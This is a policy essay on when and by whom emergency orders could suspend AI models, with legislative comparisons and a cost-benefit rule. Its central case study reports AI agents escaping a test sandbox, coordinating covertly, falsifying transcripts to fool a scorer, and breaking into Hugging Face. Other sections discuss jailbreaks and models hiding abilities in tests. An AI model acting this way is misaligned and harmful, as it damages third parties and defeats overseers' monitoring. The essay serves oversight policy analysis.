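Strict rules on recusal can also make an alert harder to issue. Because the EU panel needs a majority of all its members, stepping aside has the same effect as voting no. If 15 of the 60 members had ties to the developer, an alert would need 31 of the remaining 45 votes, more than two thirds. Counting only the members free to vote would avoid this, and requiring a minimum number of them would prevent a handful from acting for the whole panel.

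The World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer can invite people with conflicts of interest to its meetings as specialists who share what they know but take no part in judging whether a substance causes cancer. An AI committee could question engineers from the developer and its rivals on the same terms, then send them out before it deliberates. The regulator would have to identify committee members' ties to developers in advance, because there would be little time to check during an emergency.

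## What evidence should be enough

Even a committee with no ties to developers has to know how much evidence an emergency order needs. A country must report an outbreak if it answers "yes" to two of the questions in WHO's Annex 2. An emergency order can take an AI system offline, so it should require more evidence than a report does. The threshold is hard to set in advance because early evidence usually reveals little about whether harm is near, and conclusive evidence tends to arrive after the harm.

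### Five kinds of evidence

A capability evaluation can reveal a dangerous ability before anyone has misused it, but it reveals much less about how urgently anyone needs to act. A model that can help design a weapon today will still be able to next year, so the result gives no particular reason to act this week. Testers also tend to turn off the safeguards, so the result describes a version that customers can't use.

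A working jailbreak is evidence about the version customers use. Its weight depends on what the model can do without its safeguards and on whether attackers could get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic defended Fable 5 in June by arguing that they could. The FRONTIER Act would weaken that defence. It excludes a model's answers from catastrophic risk if the public can already find similar information in a source "other than a foundation model", the bill's term for a general-purpose model. A developer therefore couldn't use this exclusion just because a rival's chatbot gives the same dangerous answer. Without this limit, developers could all cite each other's models, but the limit also means officials could suspend one product and leave an equally dangerous one on sale.

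Theft of a model's weights is alarming because the thief can remove the safeguards and run the model unwatched. But investigators may not know what the thief wants. A rival company might only want to copy the model, and a spy agency might keep it for years. An emergency order can stop the developer from running a system that intruders can still enter, but it can't stop the thief from running the stolen copy. A theft is therefore usually a better reason to warn potential victims than to shut down the original.

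Loss of control is directly relevant to an order because everyone outside the company relies on the controls that failed. But it ranges from the trivial to the very serious. According to OpenAI, an agent tried in May 2026 to break into an internal service to get Google Drive files it needed to complete a spreadsheet. The AI Kill Switch Act defines loss of control so broadly that a literal reading could include that incident.

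Harm that has already happened is the most convincing evidence, but it comes too late to protect the victims. It doesn't prove that more harm is coming, since the attacker may have finished. It can also be hard to trace. When Hugging Face disclosed its break-in on 16 July, it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. An official issuing an order that day would not have known which company to send it to.

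### What the laws require

Legislators have weighed these kinds of evidence very differently. Two of the four measures below are bills in Congress. The other two, California's SB 53 (a 2025 act on the safety of frontier models) and the EU's AI Act, are already law.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or damage | At least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage | Risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Same figures as the FRONTIER Act | No figures for restricting a model |
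| Near misses | Count if the model resisted shutdown, hid something from monitors or escaped control | Count as evidence of risk | Deception can count; theft and loss of control count only if somebody is hurt | Can count as evidence of systemic risk |
| Testing | Excludes incidents in red-teaming or other structured testing | Not excluded | Excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it | Excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market |
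| Result | Order | Order | Report to the state | Restriction, withdrawal or recall |

The AI Kill Switch Act has the lowest figures, but it allows the homeland security secretary to issue an order only after determining that an incident "has occurred". Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presented the bill as a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The phrase "credible risk" appears in the bill only in a passage about the graded controls that companies might have to build. A test result suggesting that a model could kill thousands would therefore not support an order, but a model hiding one harmless action from its monitors outside a test would.

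The FRONTIER Act sets higher figures but does not require the harm to have happened yet. It counts damage to intangible property but not a fall in a company's share price. The bill also improves on the definition of a "critical safety incident" in California's SB 53, under which stolen weights or a loss of control qualify only if they lead to death or injury. The bill drops that condition. If a regulator hears of a theft only after someone is hurt, most of the time in which a warning could help has passed.

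California's SB 53 gives no official the power to suspend a model. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and the Commission can rely on its own evaluation of the model. It can therefore act on a test result, but a company has little idea in advance which result would be bad enough to justify action.

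### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 attack began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. In the test, called ExploitGym, an AI agent must exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software and bring back a "flag", a string of data that proves it got in. OpenAI turned off some safeguards and ran each agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. The agents were not supposed to reach the internet freely or talk to each other, but they could all install software from a shared internal service called Artifactory.

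The trouble had started on 12 May, during training, when an agent that needed a missing file left a note in Artifactory in case another agent had it. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the service became a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to get onto the internet. An internal team noticed some of this around the same time.

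On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 4 July, the agents' traffic caused an Artifactory outage. Responders then found the intrusion, took the service offline and blocked the routes they knew about. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

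Agents found new routes the next day. The fullest account of what followed is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research and found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a new board. The main model was a highly persistent research model that OpenAI never intended to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

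Many of the agents had impossible tasks because the flaw they were supposed to use could not be exploited. They soon worked out how to generate the flags without hacking anything. But they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their actions and reject a flag they hadn't earned, so they looked for ways to fool it. They thought Hugging Face probably had clues about how the scorer worked.

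On 10 July an agent found working credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. The next day agents ran their own commands on the company's servers, and in under 13 hours they went from one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters. About 700 agents joined the attack. They acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but went ahead to help the group's research into cheating.

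The attack ended on 13 July. OpenAI did not connect it to its own models until 20 July, while following up an alert about agents that had broken into its internal research systems. It disclosed the incident the next day. It reported shutting down work on that family of models by 23 July, then found another version and shut that down on 29 July.

METR's report is probably about as good as evidence on such an incident gets, but it still has gaps. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, relying heavily on AI agents that they described as often unreliable. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. The scope they agreed with OpenAI left out the events in training and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained actions that the agents had falsified. The report appeared on 26 August, more than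 six weeks after the attack ended, so an official deciding in July would have had much less evidence.

### Would an order have been possible?

Neither House bill was law in July. The draft AI Kill Switch Act is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, so its drafters probably did not have this case in mind.

The damage alone would not have met that bill's threshold. There were no reported deaths, and *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) put the cost to OpenAI in the millions, apparently well short of $100 million. Loss of control and concealment fit the facts much better, but the exclusion for "red-teaming or other structured testing" is an obstacle. The government could argue that the bill describes red-teaming as taking place in a "controlled environment", and that nobody controlled this one after 8 July. OpenAI's lawyers could answer that "other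 structured testing" has no such limit. Oddly, the exclusion would not cover the milder escapes in May, because they happened in training, so the bill might have allowed an order over a stray message board but not over an attack on a real company.

It is also unclear which models the bill covers. A company qualifies if it offers the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. OpenAI never offered its research model to anyone, and GPT-5.6 Sol was too new to have earned anything in 2025. The government could argue that OpenAI qualifies through its older products, and that an order can then cover any of its large models. It would be better to write that into the bill.

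If the bill applied, the date of an order would depend on when the government found out. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. One team saw agents on the internet without permission around 26 May, so a report could have been due by about 10 June, four weeks before the attack. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents had not recognized the message board's significance even in early July. An order on 20 or 21 July is more realistic.

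The FRONTIER Act suits the case better because it covers internal use and unsupervised cyberattacks, and its trigger for orders does not exclude testing. Officials would still have had to find a material risk of more than $1 billion in damage. On 5 July, when agents had taken over one internal service, that finding would have been speculative, and a court might well have rejected it. By 20 July, OpenAI's agents had broken into an outside company and OpenAI itself, partly through previously unknown flaws, so the finding would have been much easier to defend.

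An order on 20 July would have come too late for Hugging Face, but it could still have been useful. OpenAI took nine more days to find and stop the last version of the model, and an order would have given the government a reason to check OpenAI's work. A private verifier might have raised the alarm sooner. Under the bill, a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

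Officials could not have issued an order under SB 53 on any date. The law probably wouldn't have required a report of the loss of control either, because nobody was hurt. The falsified transcripts might have counted as deception, although METR found that the agents were trying to fool the scorer rather than people. The EU's AI Act did not cover the research model because OpenAI had not put it on the market. The Commission also could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until 2 August.

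It makes sense to exclude tests, since a regulator that treated every alarming result as an incident would encourage developers to test less rigorously. But the exclusion should cover only tests that stay inside the sandbox, because a test that reaches somebody else's computers has become a real attack. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real-world systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

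### Is a capability result enough?

In December 2026 officials received one of the most alarming capability results so far. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into a simulated company network without human help in every completed run, according to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI had built the network, called Zero Energy, in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the country's cyber defence agency. The network had strong security controls, and AISI had not deliberately left a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

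The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation, found large gains but less dramatic results overall. On tasks involving real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39 percent of the hard challenges, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any "Elite" challenges.

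GPT-5.6 Sol also failed every attempt at Zero Energy, yet in July it had taken part in breaking into a real company, with help from a more persistent model. A poor score on a very hard test is weak evidence of safety because real networks can have easier ways in, such as passwords left online.

The public version of Astra is harder to misuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the model refused 91.5 percent of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting through, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59 percent of the time. In practice, repeated attempts resemble each other, so they aren't independent, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. Completing an attack also takes much more than one answered request.

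People who would let officials act on capability alone can argue that other evidence may not arrive before the harm. OpenAI rated its own model Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first time it has put a model at that level. It said the rating "requires stronger safeguards during development and before release", as quoted in OODA Loop's *OpenAI's Astra becomes its first AI model with critical hacking abilities*. If those safeguards are all that prevents a $50 break-in, officials who wait for proof that they have failed may not act until after the break-in.

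If an emergency order rested on capability alone, the developer could end it only by making the model worse. Competitors will probably reach the same level before long, and officials would have to suspend their models too. Legislators may want to limit how capable AI systems become, but they should do that openly and not through a series of emergencies. The NCSC treated AISI's result as a lasting change. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that it urged organisations to reassess their resilience.

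A result like this should be enough for officials to demand access to the model and test its safeguards. It might also justify briefly holding back an unreleased model, since delay is least disruptive before customers depend on it. Withdrawing a model already on sale should require some evidence that its safeguards are failing. Internal use is different because a developer may run the model with few safeguards or none, so what the model can do is close to what it might actually do.

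### When models recognise the test

All of this assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. The ExploitGym agents knew they were in a test and used the published paper about the test to work out how they would be scored. At least 20 percent of the agents METR studied showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions.

A model that recognises a test might hide what it can do, which would make a pass weaker evidence of safety. Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous, and that a test catches 90 percent of dangerous models and never fails a safe one. A model that passes then has about a 1.1 percent chance of being dangerous. If half the dangerous models recognise the test and hide their abilities, the test catches only 45 percent of them, and the chance that a model which passed is dangerous rises to 5.8 percent, still below the 10 percent chance before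 testing.

Scores can also be too high. As METR understood it, OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so agents could have passed impossible tasks by submitting the flags they had worked out. Anyone who saw only the scores could have overrated the models' skill at the assigned tasks and missed their escape from the sandbox. Officials should ask for transcripts as well as scores, and should not close an investigation because one result shows no problem.

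### A rule for deciding

A fuller version of the break-even formula p > C / (C + H) separates an order's length from its daily cost, and counts the cost whether or not the alarm is real. An order is then worth issuing when

p × H × e > c × t.

Here p is the probability that the harm would occur during the period of the order if the model kept running, H is the size of the harm, and e is the share of that harm the order would prevent. The order costs c per day and lasts t days. Capability evaluations mostly help estimate H, while a jailbreak or a loss of control raises p. Theft of the model's weights also raises p but lowers e.

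Suppose that suspending a widely used model costs $50 million a day and prevents half the harm. Both figures are invented, but the 45 days in the table is the longest a provisional order could last under the FRONTIER Act.

| Size of harm | Length of order | Cost of order | Order pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 45 days | $2.25 billion | 0.45% |
| $1 trillion | 3 days | $150 million | 0.03% |
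| $1 billion | 45 days | $2.25 billion | never |
| $1 billion | 3 days | $150 million | 30% |

A 45-day suspension would cost $2.25 billion but save at most $500 million if the harm were $1 billion, the bill's threshold. Even if that harm were certain, a suspension longer than ten days would cost more than it saved. Officials would need a narrower order with a lower daily cost.

Officials would need much less evidence to stop a model that only a few staff use. If stopping it cost $1 million a day and prevented 90 percent of the harm, a 45-day order would be worth its cost if the chance of a $1 billion loss were at least 5 percent. OpenAI's research model in July was probably closer to this case, so officials could have justified stopping it on fairly modest evidence.

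If the danger is the same every day, a three-day order needs evidence as strong as a 45-day one. The shorter order costs one fifteenth as much, so a probability p one fifteenth as high is enough to justify it. But p covers only the period of the order, so it also falls to about one fifteenth when the order is that much shorter. Both orders therefore need a daily risk of about 0.01 percent.

A short order has a real advantage when the danger is concentrated in the first few days. For example, a published jailbreak might take the developer three days to fix, with a 0.2 percent chance of a trillion-dollar disaster before the fix and almost none afterwards. The expected loss is about $2 billion, which easily justifies the cost of a three-day order but not a 45-day one.

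A short order can also give officials time to learn more. If three days of testing would show whether the alarm is justified, officials could risk $150 million to find out and commit the other $2.1 billion only if it is. This supports a short order only if the testing depends on it. If a developer lets testers in while the model keeps running, officials can get the same answer without a suspension, but they must accept three more days of risk.

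### Objections to the rule

The rule assumes that every day of an order costs the same, but the first day may cost the most because hospitals and banks have to switch systems without warning. If a suspension costs $1 billion at once and $50 million a day after that, the threshold for a trillion-dollar harm becomes 0.23 percent for a three-day order and 0.65 percent for a 45-day order. The shorter order still needs less evidence, but the thresholds now differ by a factor of less than three instead of fifteen.

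The value of e may be much lower than one half. In November 2026 the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks, made cheaper partly by "cheap, capable open models", and found that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). If attackers can easily do without the suspended model, an order might prevent only 5 percent of the harm. The threshold for a 45-day order against a trillion-dollar harm then rises to 4.5 percent. If nobody fixes anything during the 45 days, the order only postpones the harm, and officials should not count that harm as prevented.

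Adding up dollars also doesn't show who bears the loss. The developer and its customers bear the cost of an order, while the people it protects mostly have no connection to either. An official could accept the arithmetic and still think it unfair to impose a loss of billions on one company over a small risk it did nothing to create. Compensation for mistaken orders would answer part of this objection, but it would also make a cautious treasury reluctant to approve any order.

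The most serious problem is that the rule would produce very many false alarms even when followed correctly. If officials acted at a 0.03 percent probability of disaster, they would issue more than 3,000 three-day orders for every real disaster. Each order might be sensible, but the public would stop believing the warnings and developers would treat suspensions as a routine part of doing business.

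A minimum requirement for concrete evidence would limit the number of emergency declarations. For a model on sale, the law could require evidence of at least one specific event, such as a working jailbreak, a theft of the model or an escape from a sandbox, regardless of the formula's result.

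## Which institution should hold the power

Even with a minimum evidence requirement, officials could agree that a model had escaped its sandbox and still disagree about whether to suspend it. Someone has to decide, perhaps within hours, and the 2026 proposals would give that decision to very different bodies. The ratings below are rough judgments and assume that each body already has the legal power to act.

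| Institution | Speed | Technical knowledge | Independence | Accountability | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet minister | Hours | Borrowed from agencies | Weak | To the head of government and the legislature | National |
| Technical regulator | Hours to days | Good, if well funded | Moderate | Mostly through a minister | National |
| Independent commission | Days, because members must vote | Good, if well funded | Depends on whether members can be dismissed | Indirect | National |
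| Court | Hours to weeks | Weak, relies on the parties | Strong | Written reasons and appeals | Companies in the case |
| State government | Hours to days | Usually weak | Varies | To state voters | Companies in the state, unless federal law overrides it |
| Developer | Minutes | Best | None | Mainly to its owners | Its own models |

The developer knows the system best and can act fastest, but it can't judge its own system independently, which is the main reason to give the power to another institution.

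### A cabinet minister

The AI Kill Switch Act would give the power to the homeland security secretary. Under the U.S. House of Representatives draft of 13 July, the secretary would act through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the department's cyber defence agency. The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but neither could veto an order.

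The bill lets the secretary act even if the developer's own controls have not failed. Some of its triggers, such as a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, are failures of control, but others are not. If a model caused ten deaths and its developer switched it off within a minute, the secretary could still issue an order, as long as the order was "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. This is probably the right rule, because a developer that thinks it has fixed a problem may be wrong, as OpenAI was in early July.

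A company that disobeyed an order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day. That is a lot for the smallest companies the bill covers, which earn about $500 million a year from their models. But a company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year takes in over $20 million a day, so it could pay the fine out of its daily revenue. The attorney general could also ask a court to enforce the order, which may matter more to a company of that size.

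One department would do almost everything under this bill. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* notes that CISA would write the rules on which companies and systems the bill covers. The secretary would then decide whether an incident had happened, issue the order, check that the company had obeyed it and hear the company's first appeal. This would allow fast action, and Congress would know whom to blame, since the secretary must report to it on every order. But no one outside the department would review the decision until the company went to court.

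The sponsors argue that the government will act in an emergency anyway, so it should have a law written for the purpose. Rep. Lieu's office complained that in June the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic. A minister is also better placed than a technical specialist to judge whether an order is worth the disruption it would cause.

A secretary could use the power against a company the government dislikes. This is a realistic worry, given the August ruling against the Pentagon for retaliating against Anthropic. The secretary would first have to find that a specific incident had occurred, and a court could check that finding. But the bill's list of incidents is so broad that most large developers will probably have one in their records eventually, and a hostile secretary could then choose which developers to pursue. A narrower list would protect companies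 better than another round of consultation between cabinet members.

Critics of shutdown powers can also point to a precedent. In 2010 Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper proposed emergency federal powers over the networks behind critical infrastructure, and opponents called the bill an "internet kill switch". The sponsors denied that it would let a president turn off the internet. After Egypt's government cut off most of the country's internet access during mass protests in January 2011, the nickname became much harder to counter. The senators added a clause that expressly ruled out shutting down the internet, but Congress never passed the bill.

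The comparison is only partly fair, because an order against one model leaves people free to use other models and to publish whatever they like. Still, millions of people now use a few models to find information and write, so suspending one just before an election would affect political speech. A power limited to one named model and one recorded incident is much harder to abuse in this way than a power over "networks". The sponsors of the 2026 bill would do well to state the power's limits in the text, as the senators eventually did.

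Rep. Ted Lieu wanted the bill "across the finish line this year", according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). The bill was still in committee at the end of November, and it will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### Anthropic's proposals and the charge of capture

Anthropic would give the power to the Commerce Department, which would in effect be the only agency able to stop a model. In October the company was lobbying for a draft bill based on a policy framework it had promoted since June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. An outside evaluator registered with the department would periodically examine each developer and its models. The government could block a release only if the feared harm reached roughly the figures in the FRONTIER Act.

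Anthropic wanted to give this power to the same department that had taken its models offline in June. The export order behind that shutdown had no threshold and no end date, so almost any written standard would protect the company better.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the government should be able to block risky training as well as releases, with evaluators working inside the laboratories. He also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The power to block training would let officials act before there was a product to withdraw, but they would have to judge an unfinished model.

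David Sacks, who had defended the June order, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term usually means that an industry controls its own regulator. Here the suspicion is that a leading company wants rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The suspicion has some merit, because the cost of on-site evaluators is a much smaller share of revenue for a large company than for a small one, and a compulsory wait could preserve the leader's advantage.

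The charge is less convincing against a power to shut models down, because that power falls mainly on the companies with the most capable models, including Anthropic. Capture could still affect how an agency uses the power. Anthropic's draft would let a developer pay its evaluator as long as the payment doesn't affect the evaluator's independence, and somebody has to check that it doesn't. That would presumably be the Commerce Department, which would need enough staff of its own to notice a lenient report.

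The Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, has few experts. A draft bill called the Great American AI Act would give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. The summary by the Office of Rep. Obernolte, one of the bill's sponsors, says CAISI could also charge fees to large developers and pay experts more than the normal federal scale. That would be a big improvement, but the yearly funding would only equal the computing cost at which a single model comes under the AI Kill Switch Act. Homeland Security is hardly better off, since CISA, its cybersecurity agency, lost about a third of its staff in 2025.

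Money may not be enough either. Khan (2026) found in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI's June proposal for federal rules relied on evaluation methods that do not yet exist. An agency without good tests has to choose between trusting the developer and trusting whoever raised the alarm. In June the Commerce Department acted on a report from Amazon, and it might well have done the same if it had held a formal shutdown power.

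Agencies often become competent at routine regulation by doing it, because they can learn from small mistakes. Emergency orders are rare and expensive, so they are a poor way to train staff. Congress could start by giving the agency the power to inspect models and require reports, so that it has practice before it has to decide on a shutdown.

### The 737 MAX

People often expect a technical regulator to act faster than a politician because it understands the danger better and worries less about votes. The Boeing 737 MAX is a good test of this, since dozens of governments had to decide in the same week whether to ground it.

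The first crash, in Indonesia in October 2018, killed 189 people. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), told pilots how to handle the suspected fault but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In December an internal FAA analysis estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. On 10 March 2019 a second aircraft crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. Governments then acted in this order:

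- On 11 March China's aviation regulator grounded the country's fleet of nearly 100 aircraft, citing similarities between the two crashes.
- On 12 March Britain and the European Union's aviation safety agency followed. The FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said that its review so far gave "no basis to order grounding the aircraft".
- On 13 March Canada's transport minister, Marc Garneau, grounded the aircraft, citing new satellite data about the Ethiopian flight. A few hours later President Trump announced that the United States would do the same, and the FAA issued the order.

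Technical regulators were therefore both the first to act and among the last. China's regulator considered the similarity between the crashes enough evidence to ground the aircraft, while the FAA wanted data that linked them. The FAA also had more to lose, because it had certified the aircraft and let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work. Grounding the aircraft would suggest that the FAA had been wrong to approve it.

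Most of the world had already grounded the aircraft by the time Trump spoke, and Boeing's chief executive had telephoned him the day before to say it was safe, so the case does not show that politicians are faster. The FAA said it changed its mind because of satellite data and new evidence from the crash site, both of which arrived that day. China acted quickly, but it did not have Boeing to protect and was in a trade dispute with the United States, so its speed is not purely evidence of good technical judgment.

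The 737 MAX case suggests that the speed of an emergency order on AI would depend more on the evidence required and the regulator's own stake than on whether an engineer or a politician is in charge. An agency that tests a model before release and finds it safe enough will be reluctant to suspend it a week later. Congress could reduce this problem by giving approvals and emergency orders to different offices. It also helped that more than one regulator could ground the 737 MAX, so European passengers did not have to wait for the FAA. If a law made one US department the only body able to stop a model, Americans would depend on that department's judgment.

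### An independent commission

Congress has traditionally shielded regulators from the president by creating commissions, whose members usually come from both parties and serve fixed terms that end in different years. The president could dismiss them only for a reason such as neglect of duty. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license advanced AI models. Their framework didn't become law, but an independent body is an obvious answer to the fear that a minister would use shutdown orders to punish a company.

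The Supreme Court has made it much harder to protect regulators in the United States from dismissal by the president. Since *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* in 1935, the Court had allowed Congress to limit the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission. In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, without giving any of the reasons listed in the law, and in 2026 the Court sided with him in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

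Congress can still create a bipartisan AI commission and require a recorded vote and published dissents, but it can no longer count on a law that stops the president from dismissing the members. Ordering a company to switch off its product is a clear use of executive power, so the commission would have a weak case for an exception to the president's removal power. The Federal Reserve may have an exception because the Supreme Court, in a 2025 order, called it a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" with a distinct historical tradition, a description that would hardly fit a new AI regulator.

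A commission would then be independent only as long as the president tolerated it. A president who wanted a company shut down could dismiss members until the rest agreed. As with an expert committee, dismissals could also leave the commission without a quorum. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household products, came close to this in 2025. Trump dismissed three of its five members in May, and by the end of the year it had only one.

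Defenders of the ruling argue that an official with this much power should answer to someone voters elected. This argument is serious when an order could cost the economy billions of dollars. But if the official answers to a politician, protection against abuse has to come from elsewhere, such as a narrow legal test or a court. Countries whose constitutions let regulators keep their posts after a change of government can still create an independent commission.

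### A court acting on application

US consumer law offers a model for using courts. If a product is an imminent hazard, the Consumer Product Safety Commission can ask a federal court to seize it or restrict its sale. The commission's officials supply the expertise, and a judge decides whether the evidence is good enough. Federal judges have life tenure, so the president can't dismiss one for refusing the request.

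Courts can act quickly. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side if the harm would otherwise happen first. Such an order normally lasts up to 14 days. If the Commerce Department had needed one in June, it would have had to put its evidence about Fable 5 in writing, under oath, before Anthropic switched anything off. That requirement alone might have exposed the disagreement over what the jailbreak could do.

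The weakness of giving courts this power is that few judges have the technical knowledge to tell a serious jailbreak from a trivial one. In an urgent hearing, the government may also be the only party with time to prepare. A cautious judge may defer to any official who mentions national security, or refuse because the evidence is unfamiliar. Courts can also disagree, as the two that considered the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic did.

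Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, reported that Senate negotiators were debating in September how to involve federal courts if the government wanted to block a model, and that companies would be able to challenge the decision there. The commerce secretary could also demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable care and send government auditors to test its products.

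If the government needs a court's permission to shut down a model, the model stays on until the judge rules, and the public bears the risk of delay. If the government can act first and the company has to sue, the company bears the cost. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that senators had not settled how much power the government would have and disagreed over who should run the safety tests.

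The talks had stalled by the end of September. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said there was no bipartisan agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Even a bipartisan bill might fail, because Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate. The June order is one example of how those powers can be used.

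### California and the role of the states

On 18 November California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. The state would also set safety standards for all AI developers, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and be able to limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Newsom had vetoed a bill with a "kill switch" requirement in 2024 and revived the idea in a September executive order, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026).

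The recommendations are not law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

California has an unusual advantage because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based there. Its officials could serve an order on the people who run the models, and stopping a model there would protect users everywhere. But people in other states and countries can't vote for California's governor, whose decision could cut off a hospital in Ohio from its software. Developers could also argue in court that one state was regulating the whole country's commerce, and some might leave the state.

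Supporters of state authority see it as insurance against a federal government that doesn't act. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups urged Congress to set a minimum standard and let states go beyond it. The Senate draft would instead have blocked states from enforcing their own laws on some AI risks. The Great American AI Act would override state laws more broadly. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the act the best federal framework yet proposed but judged it harmful on balance because of this override.

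The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan proposal from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, favors the states. Its outline of 19 November includes "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The announcement promised due process but did not name the body that would hold the power. Targeted News Service reported that the sponsors had released a discussion draft by 2 December. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that "serious and immediate danger" is a matter of judgment, which makes the choice of institution more important.

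Emergency orders can be handled separately from minimum federal standards. Different reporting rules in fifty states would be tolerable, but a model that runs on shared servers is either on or off for all of them. If California suspended a model and the federal government thought the suspension was endangering national cyber defence, the developer would need to know which to obey. A reasonable compromise would let a state start a short suspension when federal officials had not acted, and let a federal body end it.

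### How the European Union divides the job

The EU has already settled a similar conflict between its member states and its central institutions. Under the AI Act, the European Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most AI systems, the products that companies build on models, such as a tool that screens job applicants. When the same company makes both the model and the product, the Commission's AI Office can supervise the product too.

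This arrangement prevents 27 national authorities from issuing contradictory orders against one model. It also gives the power to the Commission, which has the EU's technical staff. But people will often notice a danger first in one product in one country. The national authority can restrict that product, but the underlying model remains available through other products until the Commission acts. The authority can ask the Commission to use its powers over the model but can't compel it to.

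The Commission is also less independent than a specialist agency would be. Its leaders are politicians who negotiate trade with the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. A decision to withdraw an American model could easily become part of those negotiations, and a company or foreign government would suspect that it had, even if the evidence for withdrawal was good. Published technical findings from the AI Office would help reduce that suspicion.

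### Leaving it to the developer

California's current law, SB 53, relies mainly on developers. Each large developer must write and publish its own plan for finding and reducing catastrophic risks, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains. New York and Illinois have also passed laws built around transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

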